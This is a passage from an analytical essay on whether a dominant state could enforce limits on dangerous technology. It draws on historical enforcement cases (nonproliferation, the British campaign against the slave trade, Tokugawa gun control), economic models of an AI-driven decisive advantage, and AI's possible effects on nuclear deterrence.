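Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, the United States shifted from trying to keep its monopoly to trying to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The historian Francis Gavin argues in "Strategies of Inhibition" (2015) that Washington did this to friends as well as enemies, and that it was a goal in its own right, not just a by-product of containing the Soviet Union.

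The United States discouraged friendly countries from building nuclear weapons mainly by promising to protect them. Its guarantees, often backed by troops and bases, gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own weapons. It could also threaten to withdraw its protection. In the 1970s it warned South Korea that a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium would endanger the alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase. In 1988 it made Taiwan shut down a secret weapons programme after a senior Taiwanese nuclear engineer defected.

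Sanctions and force worked less reliably. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear programme, but restored it two years later because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan tested its first bombs in 1998. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely over weapons programmes that turned out to no longer exist. In 2025 it bombed Iranian enrichment plants, though bombing cannot destroy the knowledge of how to build them.

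American dominance does not fully explain the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, because the Soviet Union was also a superpower for the first 40 years of the nuclear age. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in "Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" (2015) that the two superpowers worked together to limit the spread of the bomb because both stood to lose influence and safety if more countries acquired it. When they colluded, a weak state that wanted the bomb could not play one off against the other. The two governments drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and pressure from several governments stopped the test.

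Cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union had limits. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy sound out Soviet leaders about action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but they showed no interest. In 1969, after clashes on their border with China, Soviet officials asked how the United States would react if they attacked Chinese nuclear sites, and the United States was unwilling to go along. China kept its bomb because the two superpowers never wanted to disarm it at the same time.

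Roughly 30 countries have explored, sought or possessed nuclear weapons, and nine have them now. Sweden, Switzerland, Brazil, Argentina and Libya gave up their programmes. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them as apartheid was ending. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent Russia the warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

Besides the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons. Although the United States was the strongest state, it did not control even its friends. Britain and France were American allies, and Israel and Pakistan depended on American help to varying degrees.

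South Korea and Taiwan are the clearest examples of American power helping to stop countries from building nuclear weapons, because both were well on their way and depended on American protection. Sweden and Switzerland were neutral and had their own reasons to stop, including the cost and the danger of becoming a target. Brazil and Argentina stopped as they moved from military to civilian rule, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other. Many other countries never wanted the bomb but wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build one, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped to provide.

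Between 1949 and 1990, eight countries acquired a bomb or the ability to assemble one quickly: the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa and Pakistan. Only North Korea has done so since. The slowdown may be because a single superpower enforces better than two, or because by 1990 most countries that wanted nuclear weapons and could build them had already done so or given up. American power probably decided a handful of important cases, but joint interest kept the number of such cases small.

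Nuclear nonproliferation has also succeeded only in a modest sense. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, and that may be good enough for a weapon that governments can be deterred from using. But a system that let eight other countries acquire one of Bostrom's black balls would have failed completely.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain had even less self-interested reason to campaign against the slave trade. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar, mostly with slave labour. Parliament still banned the trade in 1807, and Britain spent the next 60 years trying to make other countries stop. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call this campaign the most expensive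 international moral effort in modern history.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost about 5,000 British lives, mostly through disease, and an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. (The National Archives' *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade* gives more than 1,500 deaths, but counts only naval personnel.) Their breakdown, in yearly averages, shows where the money went:

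| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Loss of the slave trade and its supplies | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Loss of sugar shipping | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |

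The items add up to 1.95 per cent, so there may be some overlap or a misprint. Either way, policing other countries made up less than 3 per cent of the total. Nearly all the rest came from Britain giving up slavery and the slave trade while its competitors carried on. By 1850 Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15 per cent. An enforcer that has to give up a profitable technology may likewise lose far more money by doing so than it spends on inspecting others.

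The policing cost a small share of income but took up a sizeable part of the navy. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that the patrols used more than 14 per cent of the fleet at their peak, around 1850. They captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. But when a country joined the ban, slavers switched to another country's flag. They shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade from 1811 to 1850, about a third fewer than in the 1790s. The number of people freed in the whole campaign equals about 7 per cent of the number shipped in those four decades.

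Britain achieved much more when it put pressure on the countries buying slaves. A law of 1845 allowed the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships, and in 1850 a British squadron did so inside Brazilian waters. Brazil, by then the largest market, passed and enforced its own ban that year. Cuba's slave imports ended in 1867, also under British pressure. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of the trade.

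This worked on Brazil because Brazil was weak. France and the United States suspected that Britain wanted to control the seas, and their anger over searches of their ships contributed to a war scare between Britain and the United States in 1841. In 1845 Britain had to suspend its search agreement with France. Until 1862, the United States did almost nothing to stop slavers from using its flag.

Historians disagree about Britain's motives. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, writes that Parliament knew in 1807 that the United States was about to end slave imports and did not want it to get the moral credit. That may help explain why Britain banned the trade, but not why it spent money on enforcement for six decades. Gwee and Tan studied votes in Parliament on whether to end the patrols and found that members supported them mainly on principle. Sullivan, in *Britain's War Against the Slave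 Trade*, writes that in 1850 Parliament rejected a motion to withdraw the patrols. If the motion had passed, enforcement might have ended just as it was about to succeed.

The campaign is the best evidence that a dominant state can enforce a norm for generations at its own expense. But it took 60 years, and in that time slave traders shipped more than 2 million people across the ocean. An enforcer can keep trying after such failures only if none of them is fatal to the enforcer or to everyone else.

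### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries is the usual example of a society that gave up an effective weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. In 1588 the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered the confiscation of peasants' weapons. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought the leading gunsmiths under their control and required a licence to order guns. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin presented this as a deliberate return to the sword and as proof that people can abandon a technology.

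Later historians have found that there were many more guns than this story suggests. Villagers kept them to hunt and to protect their crops, the regional lords kept arsenals, and samurai went on studying gunnery. Demand for new guns may have fallen mainly because the civil wars were over. If so, the decline in guns was more a result of peace than a cause of it, although the shoguns' control over the gunsmiths probably made rebellion harder.

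The shogunate also had advantages that no hegemon has had on a world scale. It ruled one group of islands, tightly restricted foreign trade and held the families of the regional lords hostage in its capital. The arrangement lasted until American warships arrived in 1853 with far better guns. Japanese factions soon bought modern rifles abroad and used them to overthrow the shogun in 1868. A world authority would have no foreign rival with better weapons, but it would need the kind of control over the whole planet that the shogun had over Japan.

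### The cases compared

*The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) concludes from the Baruch Plan that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The other cases support this, as long as partial success is enough. They also suggest that detecting a dangerous practice is not enough to control it. British captains could recognise a slave ship on sight, but its flag often meant they had no right to board it. Enforcement was most successful where the enforcer could pressure a few suppliers or buyers who were weaker than it or depended on it.

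| Case | Could the enforcer observe the activity? | Number of suppliers | Cost to the enforcer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | Poorly, inside the Soviet Union | One country with bombs; several with uranium | Low, because it did not use force | Monopoly ended after four years |
| Non-proliferation since 1949 | Fairly well, with some secret plants | Few countries able to sell key equipment at first, more later | Alliances, lost trade and several military actions | Nine nuclear-armed states; most other programmes stopped |
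| Atlantic slave trade, 1807–67 | Well at sea, though slavers changed flags | Many ships and dealers, but few large markets by 1850 | About 5,000 lives and 1.8% of national income a year | Trade almost ended after 60 years |
| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Well for the main workshops, less so in villages | Few centres of gunmaking | Probably low, after conquest | Fewer guns made, many kept; control ended in the 1860s |

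## Could one country outproduce the rest of the world?

Britain could force Brazil to stop importing slaves because Brazil was weak. If one country produced nearly everything in the world, every other country might be just as weak by comparison. In August 2025 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued that AI might let one country do this and so gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He calls the argument speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would go to war to stop that country.

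### Why the larger economy might pull away

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes never change, so an economy eight times as large as its neighbour's will still be eight times as large a century later.

Davidson thinks AGI could make growth faster than exponential, meaning the percentage growth rate would keep rising. At present, a country that gets richer can build more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output to invest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise treats human labour as the main bottleneck to rapid industrial growth, and compares making a billion humanoid robots a year with today's car production. That would be about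 ten times as many robots as cars, but a car is about ten times as heavy, so the total weight would be similar.

Davidson illustrates such growth with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two blocs do not trade or share technology, their starting outputs are 60 and 40, and k is 0.001 a year. At first they grow at 6 and 4 per cent a year.

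| Year | Output of the larger bloc | Output of the smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Two months later the equation gives the larger bloc infinite output, so it must stop being true before then. Davidson's argument requires the equation to hold only for a while. The smaller bloc follows the same path as the larger one, eight years and four months behind. This delay stays constant, but it matters more as growth speeds up.

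The same reasoning applies to real growth rates. If one economy is 50 per cent larger than another and both grow at 3 per cent a year, the smaller one is about 14 years behind. If the leader's output later doubles every two years, its 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes it 128 times as large as the other economy. Davidson therefore thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of it. He finds it plausible that output could double in weeks with the best possible technology.

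### Trade and supply chains

Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with the rest of the world, the other countries could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest.

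He thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce 73 per cent of the total. The same increase would take China from 20 to 67 per cent. But Britain's rise is a weak precedent, because it took four centuries and left Britain far below half of world output.

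An alliance could produce more than half of world output sooner than a single country could. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about 50.5 per cent, though they would lose that majority if Australia, the smallest economy among them, left.

Even a bloc with a majority of world output would depend on others for essential goods. Many countries take part in making advanced chips, for example, and the Dutch company ASML has know-how that an American manufacturer would have to rediscover. Davidson replies that if a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep its majority and could then outgrow the rest. It could also end trade gradually, or threaten to end it to negotiate a better deal.

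This reply assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. If the leader's output fell by two-thirds and everyone else's by half, a 60 per cent share would fall to 50 per cent, which is no longer a majority.

The size of the setback also depends on when the leader stops trading. By Davidson's equation, a larger bloc that lost two-thirds of its output by stopping at the start would fall 33 years behind its earlier path, but only four months behind if it waited until year 16.5. A leader would therefore do best to keep trading until growth was extremely fast, although its rivals could learn more from it the longer it traded.

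### Copying the leader

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventor to others by trade, copying, study or theft. Copying a technology is often easier than inventing it, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, a graph in the announcement made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign companies could also buy a new robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

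A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to use German factories to build better robots. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so most of the new robots would be too, and they would build the next generation there. If several American AI companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit. If the government banned the sales, American companies would lose a lot of revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

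The strength of this objection depends on how good the followers' own AI is. Suppose AI made research in the leading country 100 times as fast as today, while foreign engineers still took a year to copy a new product. By the time they finished, the leader would have made as much progress as it would in a century at today's pace, and the copy would be obsolete. But if the engineers had AI nearly as good as the leader's, they could copy much faster. Diffusion would therefore be a strong equalising force if the leader sold its best systems abroad or had close rivals, and a much weaker one if it had a long lead and kept the technology to itself.

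Davidson suggests that two groups might try to block diffusion, either a small faction that seizes power in the leading country or an alliance led by the United States. The alliance might extend today's controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. Americans might object to excluding fellow democracies from trade, especially as it would make the United States poorer for a time. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort, or whether diffusion would still keep the leader's share of world output below 90 per cent.

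### Could the winning alliance stay together?

Suppose 100 people are equally rich. If 51 of them can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. If this continued, the leading group would shrink to 14, then 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the original 51.

Davidson answers that the members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises to one another. He finds two other answers more persuasive: a shared ideology might hold the alliance together, and if the winner were a single country, its government could stop groups inside it from breaking away.

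The second of these would not help an alliance of independent states. By Davidson's figures, the United States produces almost half the output of the alliance described above. Once the alliance far outproduced the rest of the world, a small further rise in the American share would let the United States far outproduce its allies too. The allies would therefore have good reason to keep trading with outsiders, or to demand control over some essential part of the supply chain before they joined.

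### Energy from space

A country could also get ahead of others by taking resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have vastly more energy than all the countries that remained on Earth combined.

Expanding into space might not change any country's share of world output. A country with 60 per cent of output might capture only 60 per cent of the new resources, especially if others feared the consequences of it taking them all. Davidson says it is unclear whether the first country to expand into space could take nearly everything.

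Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reached 90 per cent of world output because its technology was better. Once it approached the limits of what technology can do, it would stop growing and the others would catch up technologically. But if by then it had claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, all the other countries together would have only a ninth as many resources as it did.

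Space would become important sooner if growth on Earth sped up. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that the time until the Earth's energy resources run out is inversely proportional to the growth rate of demand. They think AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3 to 15 per cent a year, which would cut that time to a fifth. At 3 per cent, demand takes about 234 years to grow a thousandfold, and at 15 per cent it takes about 49. Smith works for the space company Blue Origin, which would gain from a move into space. Half a century of 15 per cent growth is an enormous assumption, so the calculation is better read as a limit on how long fast growth could last on Earth than as a forecast.

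### Could a single company do it?

Davidson also asks whether one AI company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research and then buying most of the world's computing power. Before another company caught up, it would then have to use that monopoly to acquire more factories, machines and robots than everyone else combined.

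The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, so the company could not just buy a majority. In Davidson's example, it obtains $1 trillion of capital and has nine months to use it. If that capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion. If it doubled every year, the same growth would take nine years.

He originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely because he expected physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI. A day after publishing, he added that the company would have far better AI than this by the end of a software intelligence explosion, which made the example more plausible, though he still considers it unlikely.

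A company would find it easier than a country to avoid sales that helped its competitors, because it wouldn't have to restrain many firms with different interests. But it would need suppliers, and a firm like ASML could demand a large share of the profits or wait a few months to deal with a rival. The company would also need its government to stand by while it acquired an industrial base larger than the entire country's.

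### RAND's model of a lasting lead

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models how a lead in AGI might grow or shrink. He calls a lead a "decisive economic advantage" when the leader's gains reinforce one another so strongly that the follower can no longer restore the balance. Even a small lead might qualify if it was growing, but a shrinking lead would not, whatever its size.

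Sytsma tracks how a leader and a follower differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it. When investment is slow, he also tracks the difference in other capital, such as buildings and machines. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. The leader can also spend its extra income on hardware. The follower counters this by copying the leader's technology and building its own data centres.

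If there is plenty of hardware, two equations determine whether the lead grows once any initial head start has faded. Let x be the gap in AI quality and z the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. In simplified notation:

yearly change in x = ax + bz

yearly change in z = cx + dz

Here a and d determine whether each gap shrinks or grows by itself. They are negative if copying and catching up are the stronger forces. The number b measures how much the AI improves when it is used more widely, and c measures how much its use spreads when it improves. The gaps close if a + d is negative and ad is greater than bc.

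Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so ad is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, bc is 0.01 and two equal gaps would shrink at about 10 per cent a year. If b and c are both 0.3, bc is 0.09 and the gaps would grow at about 10 per cent a year. In this second case, which Sytsma calls a development flywheel, the lead becomes lasting even though neither gap would grow by itself.

A shortage of hardware slows the leader but can also protect its lead. The leader may use its extra income to buy more chips and data centres, which let it use more AI, improve the AI and earn still more. Sytsma finds that this loop can also make a gap grow indefinitely, even if the underlying technology spreads quite freely.

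Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with random values for most of the model's numbers. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to opportunities either quickly or slowly. The table shows how often the gap would eventually close, and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's by year 20. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio.

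| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common but hardly affected how often the gap closed. In the remaining runs, the lead grew so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

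Of the runs with a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent involved self-reinforcing AI progress, meaning that *a* was positive. Hardware investment was the main cause in most of the others, and the development flywheel was the main cause in only two runs. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it.

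Sytsma then reran these cases with the follower trying to stop the leader once the leader was five times as rich. In the strongest version of a policy he calls full-stack denial, the follower slows the leader's research and limits its access to hardware. This prevented the hundredfold gap in 11.5 per cent of the cases with self-reinforcing progress and in 92.8 per cent of the others. A milder policy, which kept the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevented it in less than 1 per cent of the self-reinforcing cases and 19.3 per cent of the others. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial then prevented the gap in about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases.

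### Why these percentages are not probabilities

Sytsma drew most of his numbers from wide ranges, treating every value in a range as equally likely. He did this to explore what might happen, because there is little or no evidence about many of the values. Different ranges would have given different percentages, so the results do not mean that a country with a two-year lead in AGI has a 62 per cent chance of becoming 100 times as rich as its rival.

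The number a matters most. In Sytsma's model, the gap grows whenever a is positive, whatever the other numbers are. He drew a from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. His choice of range therefore meant the gap could close in at most about three-eighths of them.

The upper limit of 0.50 depends on guesses. Sytsma started from an estimate of how much AI could speed up software research. He assumed that only the leader had automated this research, that half of software progress mattered for the quality of technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a lead after others had copied what they could. If he had assumed that only 5 per cent would remain, the upper limit would have been about 0.1, and only about a quarter of the range would have been positive.

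Self-reinforcement is also hard to sustain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in efficiency, which let developers run more automated researchers, from gains in what those researchers can do. Progress slows without efficiency gains, because the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and without capability gains, because humans become the limiting factor. Sytsma holds *a* constant for 20 years, so a self-reinforcing lead never weakens in this way in his runs.

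The results for denial also depend on how strong a policy he chose. His strongest version reduces *a* by 0.06, too little to make a value like 0.3 negative. A harsher policy would have worked more often, though a follower with a fifth of the leader's income might not be able to carry it out. The figure of 92.8 per cent comes from only about 80 runs.

Sytsma acknowledges several limitations. His model has only two blocs, so the follower cannot gain strength by allying with a third country. He leaves out trade in goods and services, through which the leader might enrich its rival. He also assumes that AGI stays under human control.

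More narrowly, the simulations show that a lead could become permanent without an intelligence explosion, if investment and experience widen it faster than copying narrows it. They also suggest what to measure: how fast a lead in AI quality shrinks, how much real-world use improves the systems, and how much of the resulting income is spent on hardware.

### Would growth speed up that much?

Sytsma assumes in his main model that AGI can fully replace human labour. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that, under a similar assumption, economies might grow about ten times as fast as the richest ones do today if people can accumulate AI the way they accumulate machines. It also considers why this might not happen, including tasks that are hard to automate, regulation, and people's preference for having humans provide some goods and services.

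Many economists emphasise the tasks that are hard to automate. If a product takes ten steps of a day each, and AI makes nine of them 1,000 times as fast, the whole job still takes just over a day. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the remaining steps weak links and argues that growth will accelerate only when machines can do the vast majority of them. He points out that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American growth has stayed at around 2 per cent (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). Even so, Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will accelerate growth.

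The results of his model with Christopher Tonetti vary widely with how fast AI improves. In one version, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion becomes detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest version, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. The blogger himself expects at least 30 per cent, because he thinks automation will come sooner than the model assumes. Estimates in the wider literature vary just as much. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares scenarios based on published work, with growth ranging from 0.12 per cent a year to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 30 per cent or more.

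Whether Davidson's argument works depends on these differences. In the earlier example, one economy is 14 years ahead of another on the same path. The table shows how much larger the leader would be after growing for 14 years at each rate.

| Yearly growth | Leader's size relative to the follower | Leader's share of their combined output |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 13% | 5.5 times | 85% |
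| 30% | 39 times | 98% |
| 41% (doubling every two years) | 128 times | 99% |

On these numbers, even in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, the leader would become much larger than the follower, but the follower would not be negligible. A follower that copied the leader well would do better. The dominance Davidson has in mind would require faster growth than most economists expect, though they may be wrong. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

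### What economic dominance could buy

A country with 99 per cent of world output could double everyone else's income by giving away about 1 per cent of its own output. Aschenbrenner's proposed exchange of benefits for safety rules would therefore cost it very little. The country could also threaten to cut off trade that others had come to depend on.

But the advantage would probably come too late to control the first dangerous AI systems. Even in Sytsma's runs with self-reinforcing progress, a leader that started with powerful AI typically took about ten years to reach a hundredfold gap. Rivals a few months or years behind would have time to build their own powerful AI. An economic lead might be more useful against dangers that appeared later, after the gap had grown.

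Economic dominance is also different from the ability to make other countries obey. Sytsma describes a decisive economic advantage as "not a claim about coercive dominance" and leaves open how much political or military power it would bring. His hundredfold gap is in income per person, so the gap in total resources would also depend on the size of the two populations. The American economy is already roughly 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

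## Could one state overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents?

A small, poor country can deter a far richer one if it can destroy some of the richer country's cities. The political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea as an example in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has about 7 per cent as many people as the United States and 2 per cent as many as China. Before 1945, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it, because its defence depended on how many soldiers, tanks and aircraft it could pay for. With nuclear weapons, it can do terrible harm to an invader's population without first defeating the invader's army. North Korea could still do this even if AI made the American economy ten times as large.

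North Korea is an imperfect example because nuclear weapons are not its only deterrent. It has had a defence treaty with China since 1961, its artillery can reach Seoul, and nobody invaded it between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006. Russia is a clearer case. Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote an article on AI and nuclear deterrence with Nikita Lalwani, told 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far superior. But if the United States pressures Russia over something Russia cares about enough, Russia can respond by raising the risk of nuclear war.

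### War as an auction

Fearon compares major wars before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few nuclear weapons, and a side losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. So how much each side cares matters at least as much as how strong it is.

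Suppose a superpower values overthrowing a hostile regime at 10 and losing several of its own cities at minus 1,000 (the figures are invented). It will attack only if it thinks the chance of losing those cities is below 1 per cent. The regime's leaders may accept a much higher risk, since they would probably die if they were overthrown. Doubling the superpower's economic output doesn't change these calculations. To win, the superpower has to make retaliation less likely or care much more about overthrowing the regime.

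A dominant power that wanted to stop a technology that could end civilization might value success much more. If it valued success at 500, it would attack at any risk below 50 per cent. The other side's bid would depend on what the dominant power demanded. Winter-Levy says that nuclear weapons limit coercion most over matters such as a state's territory and the survival of its regime. They may be less effective at protecting a country's right to run a particular laboratory. A dominant power might therefore be able to enforce a narrow safety rule on a nuclear-armed country, as long as that country did not see the rule as a first step towards subjugation.

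To dominate its rivals completely, a state would need a way to overcome their nuclear deterrents. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider three: destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disabling the systems that carry the order to launch them, and shooting down whatever it launches.

### Destroying every weapon at once

Several writers think AI could make the first of these feasible by locating an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers. Rendall and colleagues list among them Leopold Aschenbrenner, as well as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) explains how software might combine information from drones and other sensors quickly enough to follow launchers almost in real time, and how it might help navies search for submarines.

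The US Navy set a partial precedent from the 1960s to the 1980s. According to Winter-Levy, it was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But the United States could not have been confident of finding them all, and the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

Faster science might produce another such period. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040, the technology would have advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old pace. The United States is building a class of 12 missile submarines. Before the last of them first went on patrol, sensing technology would be 50 years ahead of what anyone had expected it to be by the end of that submarine's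 working life.

Pruet and colleagues do not predict that this will happen. They think no one can estimate how much AI will speed up such research. They contrast the goal of Microsoft's chief executive, to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI might slow science down by making flawed theories more useful for prediction. A state that designs a submarine to last for decades is assuming that AI will not greatly speed up this research.

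Sceptics first reply that the search is extremely difficult. The oceans are enormous, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. On land, Horowitz notes, an attacker who finds a launcher still has to pass its location to a weapon, and the launcher may have moved by the time the weapon arrives.

Fearon adds that a first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody could rehearse it. He draws on the researcher Edward Geist, who argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that the attacker would have to combine many incomplete and unreliable signals into one accurate picture, a problem known as sensor fusion. According to Fearon, Geist thinks results in theoretical computer science show that this problem would be intractable for any computer, however intelligent its software. Defenders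 could make it even harder by adding decoys.

If Geist is right, this is a stronger objection than the practical difficulties, because better engineering would not remove it. But a problem that is intractable in general can still have easy cases, and an attacker might be lucky enough to face one. Computers also often find good approximate solutions to problems they cannot solve exactly, though a good approximation would probably not be enough against a large arsenal.

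If an attacker must destroy 100 targets and each attempt succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the probability that at least one target survives is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The table gives this probability for other success rates and numbers of targets.

| Success rate for each target | 10 targets | 100 targets | 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
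| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

One surviving submarine could be enough to deter an attack. Winter-Levy says that it could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed it would not win a meaningful victory. Small arsenals are much easier to destroy, which is one reason China has been enlarging its own.

The calculation assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. If all 100 targets shared a weak point, such as the same faulty component, the attacker might disable them all together. In the extreme case, it would have a 99 per cent chance of destroying every target and a 1 per cent chance of destroying none. On average one target survives in both cases, but an attacker that cannot tolerate any survivors would much prefer the shared weak point. To avoid such a weak point, the United States divides its weapons among submarines, missile silos and bombers. Britain relies on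 submarines alone, so one breakthrough in detection could threaten its whole deterrent.

A state could also attack each target twice. Two independent attacks, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, would destroy a target 99.99 per cent of the time, and the chance that any of the 100 targets survived would fall from 63 to 1 per cent. But the second attack would also fail if the first had failed because the state was wrong about where the target was.

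Better AI could help the defender too. A writer for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, expects AI to improve camouflage and deception as well as detection. For example, underwater drones could imitate the sounds of missile submarines, and false images could corrupt an enemy's satellite data. An attacker might gain a lead without being sure of it, or lose the lead before it could act.

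The defender can do this only if it has reasonably good AI and enough time to respond. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a large lead in AI could undermine mutual assured destruction. Lalwani, who is generally sceptical, agrees that a very fast takeoff could "really change the calculus". The leader would still have to turn its discoveries into working sensors and weapons before its rival noticed and dispersed its forces. Against a rival with 100 or more well-hidden targets, it would need an extraordinary technical lead and extraordinary amounts of secret manufacturing.

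### Missile defence and command systems

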